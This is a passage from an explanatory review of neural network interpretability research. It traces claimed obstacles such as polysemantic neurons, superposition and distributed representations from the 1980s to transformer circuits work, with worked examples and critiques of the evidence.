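# Declared obstacles in neural network interpretability research and what became of them

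## Key terms and the four ways a declared obstacle can turn out

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that an automatic training process adjusts. Developers design the training process but do not choose the individual numbers, and the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain networks by studying the computation inside them. Since the 1980s, researchers have several times declared that some property of networks is an obstacle to understanding them. For example, single units may not correspond to single concepts, or a network may store more concepts than it has units. Judging how these declarations turned out requires defining a few terms carefully, because papers often use the same word for different things.

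### Neurons, activations and directions

A network passes numbers through a series of layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer between the input and the output. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. One common function, the ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero.

A layer with 1,000 neurons turns each input into a list of 1,000 activations. This list is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. A direction is an arrow in this space, defined by a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another. A single neuron corresponds to an arrow along its own axis.

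Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the part of the network. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the neurons sit in the MLP layers, where the fixed function acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that this encourages meaningful quantities to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it. The residual stream is the shared running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and nothing in its design favours one axis over another. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special.

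### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a car" or "this text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and found fault with each. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" is as good a feature as either one alone. If only properties that humans understand count, the definition excludes properties that a network has learned but people have not discovered, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They preferred to define a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

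Actual usage is looser still. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that go by the name: single neurons, directions, the entries of a learned dictionary of directions, and the components of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends distinguishing the content of a representation from its vehicle, which clears up some of the confusion. If a neuron or direction represents "this is a car", that statement is the content and the neuron or direction is the vehicle. Much of the field's work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the vehicle is always a direction and that the contributions of several features add up.

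A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how detectors for wheels and windows feed into a car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1.

### What it would mean to reverse-engineer a network

Researchers usually compare a neural network to a compiled program whose source code is missing. In Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the network's parameters correspond to the program's binary code, its activations to the computer's memory, and its neurons or directions to variables. An instruction such as "add five to x" means little to an engineer who does not know what x stands for, so the engineer must first work out how the memory divides into variables and then what each variable holds.

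*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. The study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 shows how the last two steps can go when the first is easy. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues started with neurons that seemed to respond to curved lines at particular angles. They generated artificial images that excited these neurons as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. When they rotated photographs that excited one neuron, its activation faded and that of the neuron for the next angle rose. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own explanation, and it closely mimicked the trained one.

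For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Cataloguing inputs and outputs cannot provide this understanding because there are far too many possible inputs. Researchers hope instead to find parts that a person can understand one at a time, so an obstacle to decomposing the network into such parts threatens every later step.

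### Polysemanticity, superposition and distributed representation

Polysemanticity is the observed tendency of some neurons to respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neuroscientists usually call the same phenomenon "mixed selectivity", according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Polysemanticity makes circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can consider separately.

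Applying the label takes some judgement. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, contrast a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which share an obvious meaning, with one that responds to dice and poetry. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two is subjective.

Superposition, one explanation of polysemanticity, is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as slightly overlapping directions. A small example shows why the observation and the explanation need separate names. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts matter for its task: cars, cats and dogs. Activations can be negative, as in many of the toy networks researchers study. The table gives the activations of neurons 1 and 2, in that order, when exactly one concept is present at full strength.

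| Arrangement | Car | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per concept, dogs ignored | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The same arrangement, rotated by 45° | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0 |
| Three directions, 120° apart | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.97, 0.26 | 0.26, −0.97 |

In the rotated arrangement, neuron 2 responds equally to cars and cats, while neuron 1's activation rises for cars and falls for cats. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic, even though the layer holds only two features in two dimensions and their arrows still meet at a right angle. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 recovers the strength of "car" exactly, whether or not a cat is present. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a rotation of this kind to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, but the overlap between directions does not.

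With three directions 120° apart, the neurons are polysemantic again, but this time the layer stores all three concepts, and no rotation can give each its own axis. Reading along the "car" arrow now gives 1 for a car and −0.5 for a cat or a dog alone. This unwanted −0.5 is called interference. A ReLU at the point of reading sets it to zero, so the reading is exact as long as one concept appears at a time. When a car and a cat appear together, each reads as 0.5. When all three concepts are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for an empty picture. Shi and colleagues work out this collision for this geometry. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, meaning features that are each absent from most inputs.

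Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition in ways other than rotation. A layer can multiply two quantities x and y by using x + y and x − y, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, and the neurons involved will respond to both quantities. A neuron might also track a single concept that people have no name for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, allow for such concepts in their definitions, and they cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons formed even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. They conclude that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. That seems right because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, one well-studied neuron is enough to demonstrate polysemanticity, but conclusively demonstrating superposition requires identifying more features than there are neurons.

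Distributed representation is an older and wider idea. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined it as a scheme in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. They contrasted it with a local representation, which gives every entity its own unit. Later authors have narrowed the term. Gurnee and colleagues use it only for a feature whose direction does not lie along a single neuron.

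The wide sense of "distributed representation" covers arrangements that differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates two of them with an example of coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscience literature. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen combinations, so a local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A network could instead use eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a red square by activating "red" and "square" together. Olah calls this composition. It is distributed because no single neuron stands for the red square, but it is easy to interpret because each neuron has one meaning. The network could also number the combinations in binary and use only four neurons, none of which means anything in isolation. Olah treats this as an extreme form of superposition. A declaration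 that distributed representations block interpretability may therefore be true of the binary code but not of the compositional one.

Superposition can occur without distributed representation in the narrow sense. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer of a hundred neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer has twice as many features as neurons, but each feature occupies a single neuron, and the rest of the network can use context to distinguish the two features that share it.

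These distinctions determine which remedies could work. Finding better axes is enough if the problem is a rotation. If the problem is superposition, a method must be able to return more directions than there are dimensions, or it will miss some features. The best-known candidate is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

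### Three strengths of claim

A declared obstacle is a claim that some property of neural networks blocks a method or a research program. These claims come in three strengths, and authors do not always say which one they mean.

The weakest claim is that the property exists. Careful study of one neuron can establish, for example, that some neurons respond to both cats and cars. A stronger claim is that the property makes a particular method fail. Sharkey and colleagues explain that standard dimensionality reduction fell out of favour because it cannot identify more directions than there are dimensions, so it must fail if superposition is real. A mathematical argument about the method can establish a claim of this kind, provided that the networks do have the property.

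The strongest claim is that the property defeats the whole program. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this when they called superposition perhaps the most significant obstacle to interpreting neurons in language models and, as a consequence, to the success of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. That consequence follows only if no route around the obstacle leads to the program's goal, and the failure of one method cannot establish that. In the same paper, they reported some success in finding features spread over several polysemantic neurons, using simple classifiers that could draw on a few neurons at once. Olah was more careful in a 2022 note, describing networks whose neurons nobody can understand individually as much harder but not impossible to reverse-engineer, and reserving the word "essential" for the ability to break representations into understandable parts by some means.

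### Four outcomes

What became of a declared obstacle falls under one of four headings. These are working labels rather than the field's own terms.

| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Researchers removed the obstacle | The blocked task now succeeds on the kind of network in question, and the result passes tests that played no part in producing it |
| Bypassed | Work went on without removing the obstacle | Researchers reach a useful goal by another route while the property is still present |
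| Misdiagnosed | The property was not the real cause of the difficulty | The difficulty persists in networks that lack the property, or disappears in networks that still have it |
| Still standing | The obstacle still blocks the original aim | The best current methods fail at that aim, and the failure traces back to the property |

The rotated network above is a small example of misdiagnosis. A researcher who saw neuron 2 respond to cars and cats, and blamed superposition, would have given the wrong reason for a real difficulty in reading the neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* raises the related possibility that an apparent roadblock is an artifact of the scheme researchers use to explain the network. If "car" and "cat" were the wrong categories, the neuron would look muddled no matter how the network stored its features.

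"Solved" is the hardest verdict to justify, because success comes in degrees. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. At the lowest, some procedure can extract information about the feature from the activations better than a guess that ignores them. At intermediate levels, researchers have recovered the feature's direction, or have changed the feature and seen the network's behaviour change along the expected path. At the highest, an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts the network's behaviour in altered circumstances that the explanation was not fitted to. A method that reaches only the lower levels may be enough to bypass an obstacle, for instance when a monitor only has to detect one known concept.

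The verdict on an obstacle also depends on the aim. The same property can be bypassed for monitoring and still prevent a complete explanation. The claim that the property exists can also still hold after the claim that it makes the whole program unworkable has failed.

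## Distributed representations and the first doubts about single neurons (1986–2018)

The idea that a network might spread each concept over many units began as a design proposal, not as a warning about interpretability. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) developed it with their research group in a two-volume collection on parallel distributed processing. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart defined distributed representations in one chapter, and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky wrote another on the same theme. These researchers wanted to explain human memory and thought, and they built small networks to show that their explanations could work.

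### The case for spreading concepts over many units

Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed representations generalize automatically and use a limited number of units efficiently. Suppose a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns of activity. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, it will also treat gorillas as more likely to like onions, because the two patterns share many connections.

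To show the gain in efficiency, they described a network that links the spelling of words to their meanings through a middle layer. Each middle unit responds to a whole set of words, such as all four-letter words with a particular first letter. It then sends support to every element of meaning that any word in its set possesses. An element of meaning switches on only if all the active middle units support it, so the correct elements always switch on. A wrong element switches on only if it happens to receive support from every active unit. If u middle units are active, each responds to w words, and a fraction p of all words have the element in question, the probability of this error is

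f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1)]^u

With 10 active units that each respond to 40 words, the probability is about 0.00001 when 1% of words share the element, but about 0.85 when 10% do. The scheme therefore works only when elements of meaning are sparse, the same condition that makes superposition practical.

They also trained a small network of this kind, with 20 middle units and 20 words, until it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit slightly raised the error rate for several words rather than erasing one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of a different word. An investigator who deleted a unit to learn what it stood for would have found no single answer.

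Hinton and colleagues admitted that distributed representations are harder to think about, but they did not conclude that networks using them were unreadable. They agreed that giving each concept its own unit helps the builder of a network know what the parts stand for. However, they warned that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions. They still assigned meanings to single units, which they described as "microfeatures" of the item that the full pattern represents.

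Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, similarly held that concepts correspond to patterns over many units and that single units have finer-grained meanings, citing his work of the previous year. In *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he identified a separate difficulty with hidden units, the ones between input and output. Training doesn't specify target values for these units, so learning determines what they compute, and anyone who wants to know the microfeatures of a trained network has to discover them.

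The claim of the 1980s was thus fairly weak: concepts need not have their own units, and naming units one at a time may give a false sense of understanding.

### Random directions that look as meaningful as neurons

A much stronger claim came in 2013, when large trained networks were available to examine. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether this method revealed anything special about units. The paper is better known for showing that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

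The researchers searched images that the network had not seen in training for those that most strongly activated a given unit. They then did the same for random directions in the layer's activation space. They tested a network that reads handwritten digits and AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs. Among the digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs also formed sensible groups, both for units and for random directions.

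Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for extracting meaning, and that the activation space as a whole carries most of the semantic information. If they were right, studying a network neuron by neuron would mean studying it along an arbitrary set of axes.

The evidence for such a broad conclusion was thin. Szegedy and colleagues compared rows of images by eye and did not score how well each row matched a concept. The images that activate a direction most strongly are only a small part of what it responds to, and the researchers acknowledged that this kind of analysis does not explain a network's behaviour on other inputs.

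### Scoring units against labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced visual comparison with a measurement. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the pixels where the concept appears.

A unit in an image network of this type produces a map of activations across the picture. For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations, then compared the region above the threshold with the region labelled as a given concept. The unit's score for that concept is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, over all the relevant images. A perfect detector would score 1. They counted a unit as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, which is a lenient cut-off, although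 they found that other cut-offs did not change how networks ranked. The result for a layer is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

They checked the labels against human judgement. In the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet that recognizes scenes, raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human descriptions.

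Bau and colleagues then tested the claim about random directions by randomly rotating the axes of that last layer's 256-dimensional space. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the rotated axes should have matched about as many detectable concepts as the original ones. Instead, the number fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could reverse it. Single units in this network therefore matched human concepts far better than random directions did.

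In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number fell in both. For some rotated directions, such as one that seemed to detect heads, the top images looked highly consistent, but the score over the whole dataset was lower than for the best single unit. This may explain why the earlier comparison by eye had missed the difference.

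The same experiments showed that networks do not need interpretable units to perform well. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier on top of a rotated layer and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% with the original layer. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, sharply reduced the number of interpretable units while accuracy stayed about the same. The team guessed that this rescaling lets a network easily rotate its axes as it learns. How closely units match concepts therefore depends on training choices that developers make for other reasons.

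Network Dissection gives each unit only its best label, a limitation that mattered later because a unit with several meanings can still count as a detector for one of them. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The rotation test establishes that the neuron axes are more interpretable than random ones, which is a much weaker claim than that each neuron has one meaning.

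### A single unit for sentiment

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) appeared in the same month as the first Network Dissection paper and described a language network with one layer of 4,096 units. The network was trained to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable or unfavourable.

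Radford and colleagues then fitted simple classifiers to the network's activations and examined which units contributed most. A threshold on a single unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews by sentiment, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they held this unit's value at 1 while generating text, the network wrote favourable reviews. At −1, every sampled review contained negative sentences, although some also contained positive ones.

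The evidence for this sentiment unit is stronger than a row of matching images because it includes both a measured accuracy and an intervention. It shows that a single unit can come to represent a high-level concept without being trained to do so. This may not be common, since Radford and colleagues explained only one of 4,096 units, and sentiment is probably unusually useful for predicting product reviews.

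### Neurons with several facets

Other work from these years gave reasons to doubt that even a well-supported label on a neuron captures what the neuron does. One reason is that a neuron may respond to images that look nothing alike. The standard technique for visualizing a neuron starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, which produces one picture at a time. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, showed that such a picture can leave out much of what the neuron responds to.

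Nguyen and colleagues gathered the images that activated a neuron and sorted them into ten clusters according to how the network represented them. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 most central images and started the adjustment from that average. For the "grocery store" output neuron, this produced images of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. They set the number of clusters by hand, so the method does not show that a neuron has exactly ten facets.

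The facets of a grocery store neuron all belong to one concept, so the neuron is not polysemantic. The hidden neurons near the end of the network were more troubling because they often looked like mixtures of different high-level concepts, which Nguyen and colleagues believed nobody had reported before. The picture for one of these neurons seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most strongly included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks.

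Nguyen and colleagues considered two explanations. The clusters might have been impure, so that the method blended separate images, or the neuron might really combine several things or represent an abstract concept such as "something underwater". They tried two other visualization methods, but neither settled the matter. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* later cited this work as early evidence of polysemantic neurons, and described polysemanticity as one of the main reasons to prefer directions to neurons. However, the turtle neuron is a weak example because "something underwater" is a single concept.

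### Deleting selective neurons

Another problem is that a neuron with a clear meaning may not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by deleting units. They first measured how selective each unit was for one of the classes that the network had to recognize, such as one of the ten digits:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

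Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on the rest scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then fixed each unit's activation at zero and recorded how much the network's errors on test images increased. If the network relies most on selective units, deleting them should increase errors the most. The table gives the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in errors, which would be 1 if deleting a more selective unit always increased errors more.

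| Network | Task | Correlation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with two hidden layers | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.095 |
| 11-layer convolutional network | Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | −0.428 |
| 50-layer residual network | Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | No clear relationship |

The negative value for CIFAR-10 came mostly from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues also found that removing units reduced performance more in networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels than in networks that had learned real patterns. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, and suggested that such units might even harm performance.

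Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. First, as Morcos and colleagues noted, they measured selectivity for classes rather than features. A wheel detector would get a low score despite having a clear meaning, because it would respond to cars, buses and bicycles. Second, they measured damage across all classes together. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on one class alone, overall accuracy falls by only a hundredth of a point.

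Later research found exactly this kind of damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which appeared a few months afterwards, examined what a single unit contributes to classification. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a subsequent experiment on a scene classifier in which removing one unit that detects snow reduced accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) concluded from such results that studying single units systematically does yield insight into what a network has learned. The finding of Morcos and colleagues is still a reason not to assume that the units easiest to label matter most.

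### Word senses as sums of a few directions

While image researchers argued about whether units were meaningful, a group at Princeton worked on a related problem in language and found a solution close to the later remedy. A word embedding represents a word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which an algorithm learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Each word gets one list, even if it has several meanings, like "tie", which can refer to a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something.

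Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that the embedding of such a word is approximately a weighted sum of the embeddings that its separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, match) + α₃ v(tie, fasten)

Under their mathematical model of how text arises, each weight equals the share of the word's uses that have that sense. To test this, they created ambiguous words by picking pairs of unrelated words and replacing both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout the text. They then learned embeddings for the made-up words. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted embeddings was about 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

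Infinitely many sums give the same total, so knowing that an embedding is a sum does not reveal its parts. Arora and colleagues solved this by requiring different words to share parts. For example, the clothing sense of "tie" should use the same direction as "blouse" and "trousers". They used sparse coding, a technique with a long history in neuroscience and image processing, to find one dictionary of directions from which they could rebuild every word, using only a few directions for each. The best results came from about 2,000 directions in a space of 300 dimensions, with at most five directions per word. For "tie", the method returned directions close to words for clothing, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singing. Opera singing looks like an error, and Arora and colleagues noted that the final one or two directions for a word were often wrong.

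To check the senses more systematically, they gave the method an ambiguous word and 20 candidate senses, some of which belonged to other words. When it selected four candidates, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Non-native English speakers did about as well on the same test.

This is the main idea behind sparse autoencoders, which researchers applied to language models several years later. Word embeddings are a much easier case than the inside of a network, though, because they form a fixed table with one row per word, and a printed dictionary provides independent evidence of each word's senses. Some of the method's weaknesses also resembled later ones. Arora and colleagues had to choose the size of the learned dictionary and the number of directions per word, about 100 of the directions had no apparent meaning, and allowing more directions per word often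 added noise instead of further senses.

### How much of the doubt was justified

The strong claim of 2013, that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions, was wrong for the image networks on which Bau and colleagues tested it. It counts as a misdiagnosis of why networks are hard to read, because many neurons in these networks were hard to interpret even though the neurons did stand out from random directions. They may have stood out because the network applies a fixed function to each neuron separately.

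The weaker claim of 1986 held up better. Some concepts do have their own unit, as sentiment did in one network, but nothing guarantees this. Zhou and colleagues showed that a network can perform just as well without such units. The warning about illusory understanding also held up, since a plausible label does not rule out a second meaning or prove that the neuron matters. This obstacle remained in 2018 for anyone who wanted to explain a whole network by labeling its neurons.

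Researchers kept trying to interpret single neurons despite these doubts. The rotation result gave them a good reason to start with neurons, as those who traced circuits in InceptionV1 soon did. Researchers returned in 2026 to the question of how much neurons alone can explain. By 2018, nobody had measured how many neurons have multiple unrelated meanings.

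## Polysemantic neurons become the main obstacle for circuits research (2018–2021)

In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights. Earlier researchers had mostly asked which inputs activate a neuron. Olah also wanted to know how a network computes the neuron's activation from the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. This work grew into the Circuits project at OpenAI, which published a series of online articles about image classifiers between March 2020 and April 2021.

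Polysemantic neurons became more troublesome when researchers' aim changed from labeling neurons to reading the weights. Giving such a neuron two labels was enough for the first aim but not for the second.

### Three claims about features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the series, Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, which are often single neurons. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand. The third, which they called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They compared these claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the other, about how cells form, was badly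 wrong.

"Zoom In" acknowledged that its evidence for universality was anecdotal. It reported curve detectors, and neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in four well-known image networks. It added that circuits research could continue even if universality turned out to be false, but depended on the claims about features and circuits.

They had more evidence for those two claims. After thousands of hours studying neurons, they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable. They had also traced circuits across several layers. In one, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either orientation. Other researchers doubted that networks contained meaningful features, so the project needed at least one example that could withstand scrutiny.

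### Curve detectors as a test case

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1, each tuned to curves at a different angle. They chose curves because they are slightly more complex than the edges that everyone agreed networks detect, yet easy to draw artificially. It is fairly easy to show that strong activations coincide with curves, but they also wanted to show that the curve itself causes the activation, that its colour and texture hardly matter, and that the neuron has no second function.

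For one of these neurons, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. Images that activated it strongly were reliably curves. Weak activations were far more common and harder to interpret. When the team weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the remainder came from images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated but that contained faint curves. Artificial drawings gave cleaner results, and the best raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

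The weights provided separate evidence. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each curve detector to each of the cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. When the two detectors prefer the same angle, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later neuron therefore activates when the earlier detectors find matching pieces all along an arc, and pieces that bend the opposite way inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reported that their hand-built copy of the curve detectors responded much like the trained neurons across a range of sizes and angles.

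A working copy is much stronger support than a row of similar images, because a badly wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce one. But the team spent months on these ten neurons after expecting to need a week, although they said the basic function of a group of neurons is usually clear at a glance. Their account was also incomplete. Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in InceptionV1 that are not visible in single neurons.

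Cammarata and colleagues argued that researchers would have a path to reverse-engineering whole networks if every neuron were meaningful and formed meaningful circuits, but they already knew that some neurons were not meaningful.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the car among the dogs

The best-known exception is InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. Unlike the turtle and diver of 2016, cats and cars have no obvious broader concept in common. Olah and colleagues checked for a subtler shared concept by generating images that strongly activate the neuron. These images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than a shape common to both. They still judged the images by eye, but the check made this a more convincing example of a polysemantic neuron.

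The other example was a circuit that suggested why polysemantic neurons form. In this circuit, the car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1 connected to several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues had expected that layer to contain another dedicated car detector.

In this circuit, the network already had a neuron for cars alone and then appeared to mix cars with dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate, not simply a sign of incomplete learning. They called the phenomenon superposition and proposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Researchers at Anthropic developed the idea into a theory in 2022.

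This was a lot to conclude from one circuit. The weights showed the car feature entering the dog neurons, but Olah and colleagues' explanation also required a later neuron to separate the two again, and they did not identify one. Cammarata, who had helped find the circuit in 2019, rejected the superposition interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in 2026.

Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" and wrote that they significantly limited researchers' ability to reason about networks. They did not claim that the whole program must fail, and they thought researchers could still describe each of a neuron's meanings and, to some extent, reason about its circuits. They also hoped to "unfold" a network into one whose neurons each have a single meaning, or to train networks that never develop polysemantic neurons. They wrote that networks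 often contain such neurons but did not estimate how often, so readers could not tell how much of InceptionV1 was affected.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) added a different kind of evidence in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a widely used Google language model. They fed BERT about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. BERT's final layer turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron. They then looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most.

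The top sentences for neuron 221 among the Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from one of the Wikipedia collections were about dated historical events, and those from the novels were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looked coherent, and a researcher with only one collection would probably have accepted the label it suggested.

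To find out how common this was, two people from the team judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron, strongly activated a random direction, or were drawn at random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and a similar share of random directions (27 of 33), but for only 4 of 29 randomly drawn sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

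Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. The four collections occupy separate regions of the 768-dimensional space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. Sentences in the same neighbourhood tend to be similar, so the top ten can share a theme unrelated to the direction. The annotators' judgement also contributed, since some reported patterns almost three times as often as others.

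They also found signs that some concepts have a stable direction. They sorted each collection's sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. Randomly ordered bands would show such a trend for 1.7% of combinations of neuron and word, but each collection showed one for between 23% and 30%. For about 1.6% of combinations, the trend ran in the same direction in all four collections, which random ordering would almost never produce. Some directions in BERT therefore have a consistent meaning, but a short list of top sentences is a poor way to discover it.

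Later authors have often read the result as evidence against interpreting individual neurons. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarizes it as showing that none of the concepts suggested by the datasets reflect what a neuron encodes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) includes it among the observations that led researchers to move away from neurons. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because the "neurons" in the original study are axes of the residual stream, which have no special status, rather than neurons in an MLP layer. The experiment is stronger evidence of the danger of relying on top examples from one dataset, a method that researchers had used on neurons of every kind.

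### Understanding transformers by leaving the neurons out

The Circuits researchers provided more direct evidence about MLP neurons after several of them moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned from images to language. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to reverse-engineer small transformers the way the earlier project had approached InceptionV1. They removed the MLP layers and studied networks with at most two layers of attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another.

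Without MLP layers, and with some smaller simplifications, the calculation breaks into pieces that a person can read. In a network with one layer, the score for each possible next word is a sum:

score = effect of the current word + Σ (attention to an earlier word × effect of copying that word)

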